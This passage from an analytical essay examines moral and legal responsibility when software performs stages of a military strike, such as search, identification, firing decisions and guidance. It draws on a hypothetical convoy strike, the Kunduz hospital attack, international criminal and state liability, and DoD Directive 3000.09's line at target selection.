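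Neither condition requires a person to be present at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda that commanders can exercise control through careful planning, although they doubt that existing planning procedures are enough. They also think people can keep control by simplifying a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. A commander who sends a drone to a stretch of road with no civilian traffic does the same. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, also opposes accounts of human control that would never allow fully autonomous use, and argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use a system to extend their own will.

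A system can meet the conditions for meaningful human control and still be bad. If a commander knowingly picks a weapon that can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is plainly to blame.

### The same strike with one stage delegated

To see what difference each stage makes in the convoy case, suppose that the passengers on the bus die in each of four versions of the strike. The commander gives the same 14:10 order every time, but software performs a different stage in each version, and people perform the other three.

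**Search.** Software scans the road and sends an analyst close-up images of whatever it flags. It misses one armoured vehicle under some trees and flags the other two and the bus. The analyst expects three vehicles because the patrol reported three, and wrongly accepts the bus as the third. The commander orders the attack, and an operator steers the missile. The software made the mistake more likely, since the analyst would have hesitated on seeing four candidates. But the analyst judged the bus to be a target, and the commander could have asked for a wider view and waited.

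**Identification.** A soldier watching the video picks out all five moving objects. A classifier labels the bus an armoured vehicle and one of the armoured vehicles a lorry. The commander orders an attack on the three objects labelled military, and the operator steers a missile towards the bus, which looks like a warm smudge on a thermal camera at long range. The commander chose to destroy that object and had time to change the order, but no apparent reason to. Blame depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the label. If a clearer picture was available and the commander didn't ask for it, it probably wasn't. If the label was the best evidence available, the commander still had to decide whether it was reliable enough to justify killing, which required knowing the classifier's error rate.

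**Commitment.** The analyst identifies all five vehicles correctly. The commander has instructed the software to fire as soon as the armoured vehicles are at least 150 metres from any civilian vehicle. At 14:31 they are that far away, and the software fires. The bus is already pulling out to overtake, and it reaches the first armoured vehicle just before the missile does. The software correctly applied a rule that the commander chose, and the commander could foresee that traffic would move, but nobody considered whether to fire at that moment. A person watching the road might have seen the bus pull out and waited.

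Suppose only terminal guidance is delegated. People find and identify the vehicles, and the commander decides to attack the one nearest the bus. In the last two seconds, the missile's seeker drifts from the vehicle to the bus. The commander chose a lawful target but could foresee that the seeker might fail and that a failure here would be deadly. Nobody could have stopped the missile in time, but the same is true of an artillery shell.

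| Stage given to software | What the commander chose | What the commander could foresee | Could the commander stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | An object that an analyst had identified | That the software might miss things | Yes, until the last seconds |
| Identification | An object with a military label | How often labels are wrong, if someone had measured it | Yes, but with no apparent reason to |
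| Commitment | A rule for firing at identified vehicles | That traffic might move in ways the rule didn't cover | Only with someone watching and a working veto |
| Terminal guidance | One identified vehicle near a bus | A chance that the missile would stray | Not in the last seconds |

The four results depend on the details. If the missile had flown for minutes without a lock and then found the bus, the last version would have been a failure of identification. If the search software had hidden the bus from everyone, the analyst would have been much less responsible.

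### A sharp line or an earlier decision

These results could mean that responsibility shifts sharply at a single stage. Commitment is the obvious candidate, because the version that delegates it is the only one in which no person decided to attack at that moment. Many people who want human approval for every strike reason this way.

The identification version weakens that reading. The commander did decide, but believed that the bus was an armoured vehicle. The first premise of the gap argument requires both control and foresight. Delegating commitment reduces the commander's control over a particular attack, while delegating identification can deprive the commander of the knowledge needed to judge it. Approval restores the control but not necessarily the knowledge, as Sparrow's pilot illustrates. If one machine performs both stages, nobody knows what it is about to hit or decides to hit it,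 and the commander contributes only the limits in the order.

On the rival reading, responsibility shifts to whoever set those limits beforehand. In every version, a different choice earlier could have saved the passengers. The staff could have given the analyst a wider picture or told the commander the classifier's error rate. The commander could have written a rule with a larger margin or forbidden any shot with a bus nearby.

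This reading needs a limit on how far back responsibility goes, because every commander depends on earlier decisions by engineers, procurement officials and the parliament that voted the money. Responsibility moves back only to people who could have foreseen this kind of harm and done something about it. We trace the drunk driver's crash back to the drinking because the driver could foresee the danger then and could have taken a taxi. By the same test, the engineers answer for the error rates they reported, and the commander answers for relying on those rates on this road.

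No one can settle everything in advance, either. An order given at 14:10 can't take account of a crew that surrenders at 14:30. A commander can anticipate most of what might happen over ten kilometres of road in less than an hour, but not over a town in a day. Someone who releases the same drone over a town for a day should know this, and deserves blame for launching it if it goes wrong.

The second reading explains the four versions better, but the stages still matter. Delegating search or terminal guidance usually leaves a person to identify the target and decide to attack it. Delegating identification or commitment means relying far more on earlier decisions, which have to be good enough to justify that reliance.

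Some people will find this unsatisfying. A relative who asks why a passenger died may hear that the commander accepted a one-in-ten chance of hitting some civilian vehicle that afternoon. That answer is bleak, but it names a person and gives a reason, and Sparrow says the relatives are owed both.

### A gap or many hands

When investigators can't name one culprit, several people may be responsible. In such a case of "many hands", each of them did something wrong or failed to do something they should have, and it is hard to work out their shares of responsibility. This differs from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody involved did wrong or could reasonably have prevented the deaths. The school in Minab looks like a case of many hands, because analysts, reviewers and commanders all dealt with the outdated entry and nobody corrected it.

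Records and clearly assigned duties help with the problem of many hands, because they show who was supposed to check what. They do little about a true responsibility gap, since even a perfect log would show only that everyone had behaved properly. The remedy for a gap is to delegate less, or to decide openly that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Spreading a decision over several people can itself make it hard to say who is responsible. Suppose three officers must decide whether the drone may fire, and the answer should be yes only if the vehicle is military and the danger to civilians is acceptable. They vote on each question separately:

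| | Is it military? | Is the danger acceptable? | Would this officer fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority says yes to both questions, so the drone fires, although two of the three officers thought it shouldn't. This is known as the discursive dilemma. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Braham and van Hees proved that such a procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and its fragmentation only if a single person dictates the result. An army can come close to that by giving one commander the final decision. The theorem suggests why adding reviewers can make accountability worse, though it doesn't cover every way of dividing up an engagement or show that the commander will decide well. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points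 out that in many other uses of AI, nobody's role carries responsibility the way a commander's does.

Having one commander doesn't guarantee that every form of responsibility is in place. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished in 2021:

- In a culpability gap, there is nobody whom others can legitimately blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain why a decision was made.
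- In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from officials or institutions.
- In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

An inquiry could find one of these without the others. If the commander had carefully weighed a small risk and a seeker then failed, there might be nobody to blame, but the commander could still explain the decision to the passengers' families. At Minab, people who may be at fault are easier to find, but the Pentagon hadn't released its findings nine months after the strike.

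## Legal responsibility for a strike

A person can be morally responsible for a death without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation for an attack even if no court could convict the people who carried it out. The law has separate rules for the person who launches an attack, their commander, the state they serve and the company that made the weapon. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for wars in which people chose the targets, so a strike in which people made every decision is a useful baseline for judging what changes when some decisions are delegated to a weapon.

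### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that fires cannon from its side, attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. US Central Command (CENTCOM) published the military's findings the following April.

The crew were looking for a building that insurgents controlled. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, they mistook the hospital, about 400 metres away, for that building because it roughly matched the description. MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and staff had entered them in the no-strike list, but the crew could not readily consult it during the attack. They opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. Warnings that the hospital was under attack reached American officials from about 2:19, but had to pass through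 several levels of command. The commander on the ground halted the attack at about 2:38.

The investigators found that the attack had killed at least 30 people and injured 37. MSF later put the death toll at 42. The Recorder (2016) quotes the investigators as calling the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist".

The general commanding US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but not that they had committed a war crime, a term CENTCOM said is typically reserved for intentional acts. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative penalties. These included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining, and could end a career. Nobody faced criminal charges. The US government paid $3,000 to each injured person and $6,000 to the family of each person killed,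 according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. Zabihullah Neyazi, a nurse who lost an arm and an eye, wanted a trial in Afghanistan in front of the victims' families.

This met Bovens's definition of accountability because investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses, the people involved had to explain themselves, and some lost their posts. The inquiry also led to a useful change. According to CENTCOM (2016), the military now loads the no-strike list onto aircraft before takeoff. But officers judged other officers, the published report withheld their names, and MSF still wanted an independent investigation.

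Humans controlled the strike, and the result was an explanation and sixteen penalties, but no trial. Senior commanders chose administrative measures largely because the errors were unintentional. Criminal charges may still have been possible. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that ordinary American laws on negligent deaths could cover some conduct in war. A war crime is harder to prove, because prosecutors have to show what the accused intended or knew.

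### The person who launches the attack

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if nobody is hurt. Additional Protocol I instead requires that the attacker acted "wilfully" and that the attack caused death or injury. The United States has ratified neither treaty.

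Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general standard of "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the drone in the convoy case hits the bus, the commander's legal position depends on what they were thinking when they gave the order:

| State of mind | What the commander thought | Enough for this war crime? |
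|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wanted the drone to hit civilians | Yes |
| Indirect intent | Was virtually certain that it would | Yes |
| Recklessness | Saw a serious risk and took it without justification | Disputed |
| Negligence | Missed a risk that a careful commander would have seen | Not under either treaty, though some national laws punish it |

How far the law covers autonomous weapons depends on whether recklessness is enough for criminal responsibility, because few commanders will launch one in order to kill civilians. Bo and colleagues report that the ICRC's commentary on Protocol I counts recklessness as wilful, and that international tribunals have agreed. The Rome Statute does not mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a related idea from continental European law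 in which a person foresees that harm may result and accepts it.

In the earlier detector example, a commander who knew the odds and let the drone fire on every flag along the longer road would be virtually certain that civilians would come under attack, which could satisfy even the strict reading of Article 30. On the shorter road, where the chance of that is about 10%, prosecutors would need a court that accepts recklessness and would have to show that the risk was unjustified.

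Prosecutors would also have to prove that the commander knew the detector's error rate and roughly how much traffic to expect. A commander who never asks for the error rate is therefore harder to convict than one who does, which gives commanders a reason not to ask. Failing to seek available information about a target can breach the duty to take precautions, but that breach is not a war crime in itself. At most, prosecutors can use it as evidence of what the commander intended.

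Delegating target identification makes intent harder to prove. A commander who orders an attack on a bus because a classifier labelled it an armoured vehicle has, much like the Kunduz crew, honestly mistaken a protected object for a target. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander knew the label was unreliable. Bo and colleagues argue that users may generally assume a weapon was properly developed and tested, but that using it outside the conditions approved in its manual can be evidence of intent or knowledge.

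If the commander has delegated commitment, no person decided to attack the bus, so prosecutors can examine only the decision to release the drone. They might argue that the order was unlawful from the start, because the law requires attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective. It is unclear whether sending a weapon to find several separate targets meets that requirement. Under one reading, such an attack is indiscriminate, while another permits it if the targets are part of a larger, identifiable objective.

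An operator who could cancel the attack might see the bus during the software's countdown and let the countdown run out. Protocol I obliges states to act against grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. But the Rome Statute's negotiators could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so it is uncertain whether the ICC could convict this operator. Replacing a person's approval with a veto can therefore weaken criminal liability, even if that person sees the same information.

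Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concludes that a person would be directly responsible for an autonomous weapon's criminal acts only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime. That leaves a very large gap in responsibility. The gap is smaller if it is enough that the person was virtually certain a crime would result, and smaller still if recklessness is enough.

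### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

Commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three conditions hold:

- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes.
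- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a colonel who ignores clear signs that subordinates are killing prisoners can be guilty without having wanted anyone dead. Because the doctrine's "should have known" standard covers a negligent failure to find out, some lawyers see it as a way around the problem of proving intent when a machine makes the choice.

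A commander is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intent. Human Rights Watch regards this as the first of four obstacles to holding the commander liable. The others are that the commander may not know enough to expect the unlawful attack, that nobody can punish a robot, and that the commander may lack effective control over a weapon that acts too fast or has lost its radio link. The last obstacle already arises with drones that complete an attack after jamming cuts the connection.

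The obstacle concerning knowledge may be less serious than it looks. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. One soldier's crime usually reveals little about other soldiers, but drones running the same software are likely to share its faults. If the classifier on one drone mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, a warning to every unit with that version would give their commanders a reason to stop or restrict its use. Some lawyers go further and argue that a commander who knows an available update would make the weapon more accurate could be negligent for failing to install it.

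Some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate. Bo and colleagues describe one proposal under which a commander keeps effective control by monitoring the weapon in real time, with the power to correct its instructions and abort the attack. This might establish control, but command responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate, and monitoring the weapon doesn't meet that requirement. The proposal also conflicts with a principle that states have agreed at the UN, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

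The drone is better treated as a weapon, and the people who use it as the subordinates. If a lieutenant releases it to kill civilians, the colonel who should have stopped the lieutenant can be liable in the usual way. The same is true if software only searches for targets or steers the missile, because a person still identifies the target and decides to attack. If software identifies the target, the lieutenant is more likely to have made an honest mistake and committed no crime. If software decides to attack, there may be no subordinate between the colonel and the target.

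Command responsibility can fail even when people carry out the strike, as Kunduz shows. If the crew committed no war crime, their superiors could not be guilty of failing to prevent one. Human Rights Watch points out that delegating an attack to a machine still makes accountability harder in one respect. A court can convict a soldier who deliberately kills a civilian even if the commander had no warning, but when an autonomous weapon attacks a civilian for the first time, there may be nobody to convict until someone notices the fault.

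### The state behind the weapon

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do or wrongly fail to do. A claimant does not have to identify a guilty officer or prove criminal intent, so delegation affects this form of responsibility least. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that responsibility would be relatively easy to assign to the state that used the weapon.

The claimant does have to show that the state broke a rule, and civilian deaths alone do not prove that. Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled which unintended harms count as breaches and which are accidents. Suppose the classifier's error rate is known and misidentifying the bus was one of its expected errors. The state could call the deaths a tragic but lawful accident, and the claimant could reply that nobody should have used a classifier with that error rate on a civilian road. If the state delegated identification or commitment,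 much of the case would therefore concern testing, training and the decision to deploy.

A state can also commit a separate breach at those earlier stages. Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and a state that skips the review is responsible for that failure even if a private company wrote the faulty code. If the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, the state is also responsible for the company's conduct.

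Finding a court to hear a claim is often harder than identifying the responsible state. The US government is immune from civil suits over wartime combat activities, suits that arise in a foreign country, and suits over many policy decisions, which could include the choice of a weapon. These rules apply whether a person or software chose the target. The families of passengers killed when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 could not sue the US government because courts treated the shootdown as a combat activity.

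Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, proposes holding states accountable for "war torts", defined as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim a remedy, usually money. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases. Crootof compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines encouraged the development of modern tort law.

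The proposal suits the convoy case well. The passengers' families would not have to prove what the commander was thinking, and the state that gained from using the drone would pay for its errors. The proposal would also give the state a reason to test its classifier properly. But the families would still need a forum that could hear the claim and make the state pay.

Human Rights Watch argues that a related idea, a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault, would neither condemn a wrongdoer nor do much to deter the next one. This objection is weaker against war torts, because a successful claim would establish that the state had broken the law. By contrast, the US government made the Kunduz payments as a "gesture of sympathy". Still, a finding against a state would not satisfy someone who wants the responsible individuals put on trial, as Neyazi did.

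### Developers and manufacturers

Developers of targeting software make some of the most important decisions about whom it will attack, yet they are the hardest to prosecute. The most likely charge would be aiding a war crime, which under the Rome Statute requires that the developer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A developer who knows that a classifier confuses buses with armoured vehicles, but hopes that users will be careful, does not have that purpose.

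A developer can be liable for aiding a crime only if someone else committed or attempted it, so an honest mistake by the user can also protect the developer. Prosecutors must also connect the developer's work to an armed conflict, which is difficult if the developer finished it years before the war but easier if the company updates the software during the fighting. Responsibility is also hard to assign because many people may have contributed, including those who labelled the training images, and a commander may have changed the settings later. Delegating identification or commitment to the system gives developers more influence over who dies but does not make their purpose any easier to prove.

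Civil claims against manufacturers also face serious obstacles in the United States. According to Human Rights Watch, a military contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a danger it knew about. This immunity may not cover products that the military buys off the shelf. A second immunity covers wartime claims, and it protected the maker of the air-defence weapon that the *Vincennes* fired.

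Even without these immunities, the families on the bus would still have to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it doesn't match its design, but a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles, as its specification predicts, is working as designed. If the families argued that the design was unreasonably dangerous, they would need experts to show that a safer alternative was possible. A stray missile might be an easier case, because a broken seeker is a familiar physical fault.

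The third condition for contractor immunity, that the company warn the military about faults it knows of, could be the most useful in practice. A company that knows its classifier confuses buses with armoured vehicles may lose its immunity if it hides the fault. Telling the military protects the company and also gives commanders knowledge that prosecutors could later use against them.

### Whether existing law is enough

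Some governments think autonomy could make the existing law easier to enforce. In papers that Bo and colleagues cite, the United States argued that autonomous weapons could help people investigate and report possible violations, and the United Kingdom suggested that their automatic records might improve accountability. Some state representatives told the SIPRI researchers that programming a weapon can make its user's intent easier to establish. They have a point, because if a commander delegates commitment, there is a written instruction to fire once the armoured vehicles are 150 metres from civilian traffic, whereas an officer's reasons for firing may exist only in memory.

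But a careless decision does not become a war crime because it was perfectly recorded. The record also provides little information about delegated identification if the commander simply believed a wrong label.

Marta Bo, the SIPRI study's lead author, later wrote *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) in reply to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who favours using autonomous weapons. Bo disputes the claim that these weapons will be far more accurate than people, and denies that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, must always leave gaps in accountability.

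Existing law seems to provide a basis for accountability, though prosecutors would need clearer rules than they have now. It already covers people who intend to kill civilians or are virtually certain that they will, and it makes states responsible for breaches by their forces. It is weakest on unintended harm, as Kunduz showed, and delegation is likely to make more of the harm unintended. States could close part of the gap without a treaty by making reckless attacks a crime under national law. They could also specify what a commander must know before using a classifier's labels, so that remaining deliberately ignorant is no longer legally safer than finding out.

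An international agreement is further off, so for now investigators have to work with the existing rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, updated in March 2026, maintains that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful, but does not cover the practical problems of holding them to account. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to act at a UN arms conference that November. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal status unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

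### The records an inquiry needs

Those rules depend on what people knew and when they knew it. The Kunduz investigators could establish that the firing continued for 19 minutes after the first warning because they could time both events. An inquiry into the strike on the bus would need similar evidence from every stage:

| Stage | Records to keep | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before the engagement | The order, with its area, time limit and target profile; the software version; test results, manual and legal review | What the commander authorised and which risks they had been told about |
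| Search | Full sensor data, including objects the software did not flag | Whether the bus was visible, and to whom |
| Identification | Each label with its image, match score and threshold; the date and source of any database entry | Whether a person or the software made the mistake, and whether anyone had reason to doubt the label |
| Commitment | Who approved the attack, when they first saw the target and when they approved it; the firing mode and who set it | Whether a person decided, could only cancel, or had no part |
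| Terminal guidance | Times of launch, lock and loss of signal; any abort command; the last video received | Whether the missile strayed and whether anyone could have stopped it |

Investigators also need to know what else was on the approver's screen, because a commander cannot be held responsible for missing a warning that only the engineers could see.

The software version is just as important, because a machine-learning system can log the image it received and the label it produced without showing why it chose that label. If the military keeps the exact version and the original sensor data, engineers can rerun the same images, changing one detail at a time to look for the cause of the error. If an update has overwritten the version that misidentified the bus, they may be testing a program that no longer makes the mistake.

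These records are useful for more than criminal investigations. Bo and colleagues also recommend routine administrative and safety investigations, because harm from autonomous weapons may often result from several small failures, none of them a war crime. They argue that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing conduct back to people would probably be incompatible with international humanitarian law, and that nobody should deploy one.

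Even when a state keeps good records, outside investigators usually depend on its willingness to share evidence, unless they are acting under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The United States and Russia can each veto such a decision.

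## DoD Directive 3000.09: the line at target selection

DoD Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, applies while the military is deciding whether to develop a weapon, whether to field it and how people will use it. The rules on criminal and state responsibility apply much later, once a strike has gone wrong. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it to reporters and a co-author of the automation-bias experiments, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

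The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or things that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. According to the glossary, this means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no figure for that level.

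### Who has to pick the target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon lets its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it still counts as autonomous because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. "Identification" here means picking out an object as one to attack. Software may do the work of recognising what the object is, along with much else:

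| Stage | What software may do in a semi-autonomous weapon | What the definition requires of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find and track potential targets | Nothing |
| Identification | Identify them and point them out to the operator | Nothing |
| Commitment | Rank the selected targets and time the shot | Select the individual targets or the specific group |
| Terminal guidance | Home in on the selected targets | Nothing |

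In the convoy case, the drone could find the five moving objects, label three as armoured vehicles and outline them on a screen. After the operator tapped the outlines, software could determine which vehicle to hit first and when to fire, and the missiles could steer themselves. The drone would still be semi-autonomous, because the directive draws the line at target selection and the operator made that selection.

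All four versions of the strike on the bus, each with a different stage delegated, are on the semi-autonomous side of this line. In the version that delegated commitment, nobody decided to attack at the moment the software fired, but people had selected the three vehicles, and the software only timed the shot. In the version that delegated identification, the commander ordered an attack on the bus because a classifier had mislabelled it. The commander still selected the bus, and the definition doesn't require a good reason for the selection. This may not even count as an "unintended engagement", since the commander meant to hit that object.

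There is a case for drawing the line at target selection. If the rule only required a person to fire the weapon, an operator could comply by pressing a key without knowing what the software had chosen to hit. A rule about selection requires someone to intend to hit a particular object. But the directive's definition sets no minimum time for the choice and doesn't require the operator to have any information beyond the machine's suggestion, so an operator who accepts three suggested targets in two seconds counts as having selected all three.

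### The formation that scatters

An operator may select a whole group at once if the group is discrete. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets or a model of tank doesn't count. "Those three vehicles" is therefore a specific target group. A drone that by itself carried out an order to attack "any armoured vehicle in the valley" would be autonomous, because that isn't a specific target group.

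Noah Tan tests this definition in Just Security with the case of the brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation. At launch, the swarm appears to be semi-autonomous because its target is a particular formation. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered and the drones have to hunt for them individually. Tan is uncertain whether the swarm may continue, even within the area it was sent to search, because the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the original formation.

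On one reading, the operator selected particular tanks, and they are still the same tanks after driving into a wood, so nothing has changed. On another, the operator selected a formation that the drones could recognise by its position and shape, and that formation has broken up.

Whether the drones can tell the selected tanks from others seems a better test than either. If someone has tracked each tank since the first sighting, a drone can attack a tank that the operator picked. If the drones only compare what they see with a stored profile of that tank model, they can't tell a tank in the formation from another that was parked nearby all along. In practice they would be attacking a type of target, which the directive excludes from the definition of a specific target group. The swarm would have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight, with no change to its hardware or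 orders.

The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must break off or get more input from an operator. A swarm that arrived to find the formation gone would have to get that input, or break off if jamming had cut the link. But this rule stops the swarm only if the commander's intention was narrow. If the commander meant "destroy those tanks wherever they have gone in this area", the swarm could continue.

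The 14:10 order in the convoy case raises the same difficulty, even though the vehicles have not scattered. A patrol had reported three particular vehicles, but no operator had them on a screen. If the drone found and attacked them on its own, the commander could argue that the order had already selected a specific group, while a critic could reply that the drone selected three objects it had identified as that group.

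Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group must be. Requiring someone to keep track of the group from selection until the attack would settle most cases, but it would also rule out some attacks on moving forces that commanders probably regard as ordinary.

### Semi-autonomous by intention

The directive's two main definitions overlap because one depends on capability and the other on intent. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that could choose targets, but whose users always choose for it, meets both definitions.

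The approval rules depend mostly on how a weapon is intended to be used. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, but a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the most senior review if nobody intends any of its modes to work autonomously. Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly count as autonomous weapons by some measures, according to Just Security. They would still be exempt if the military fielded them only in a mode that requires an operator to approve each attack.

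Relying on intention is sensible up to a point, since a definition based on results would class an ordinary guided missile as an autonomous weapon every time it hit something its operator didn't choose. But people can change their intentions more easily than hardware, and on software such as Anduril's Lattice, dropping the requirement for approval may take a single setting. The directive therefore requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

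The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a firmer rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required designs that kept these weapons from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version drops this explicit requirement, though a drone designed to pick its own targets after jamming would still be autonomous under the definition.

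Intention matters most for homing munitions that lock on after launch. These are semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's acquisition basket, the area in which it can detect a target, when it switches on. The missile's category therefore depends partly on the crew's aim and timing.

The highest probability that a crew can achieve may still be low. If other vehicles are scattered at random, with *n* of them per square kilometre, and the basket covers *A* square kilometres, then:

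chance that the basket contains no other vehicle = *e*^(−*n* × *A*)

Here *e* is about 2.718. With two other vehicles per square kilometre, as in the earlier example of a missile flying without a lock, a basket with a radius of 100 metres is free of them 94% of the time, and one with a radius of 500 metres 21% of the time. The definition sets no minimum for this probability. A crew that cannot narrow the larger basket could follow its procedures perfectly and still, on about four launches in five, have at least one vehicle in the basket that nobody had selected.

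### Three signatures, twice

The category determines who has to approve the weapon. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

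Before development, these officials have to verify that the weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, and that its way of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Before fielding, they look at the results of tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to confuse the weapon. They check the training and the operators' displays, and they need evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This second review also applies to prototypes sent to war, because "fielding" covers any operational use. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires both reviews again.

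If responsibility moves back from the operator to the people who set a weapon's limits in advance, these reviews are valuable, because they identify some of those people. Four groups of weapons don't need them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by engaging equipment in attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers
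- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming

Patriot and the Phalanx gun fit the exemption for defending people. The exemption covers only equipment targets, but a crewed aircraft is presumably equipment too, so this restriction would not have saved the crew of the Tornado.

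The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the 2012 version lacked, is harder to justify. It doesn't require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming, so it covers a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat that fires at a slow vessel, even if there is time to ask a person to approve the shot.

The armed service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether an exemption applies. The directive calls for a written record of that judgment, and a working group of officials advises the service if asked. A service that wrongly classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous could therefore bypass all three senior officials without any of them knowing.

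Very little about the reviews is public. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps the services had built nothing outside the exemptions, or had interpreted them generously. In August 2023 an official told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process under the new version, but indicated that the details were classified.

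Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision makes approval easier because it clarifies the procedure. Mary Wareham, a campaigner at Human Rights Watch, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability. The criticism is fair about restraint, but a clear procedure also makes it easier to establish afterwards who approved a weapon.

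In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The directive requires weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, so the senior reviewers would have to catch such lapses. For weapons exempt from senior review, that job falls to the ordinary acquisition process.

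The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, nobody could waive the legal review. The 2023 version omits that restriction, so the deputy secretary could apparently excuse the senior officials from checking that lawyers had reviewed the weapon. A separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the armed services to obtain the legal review.

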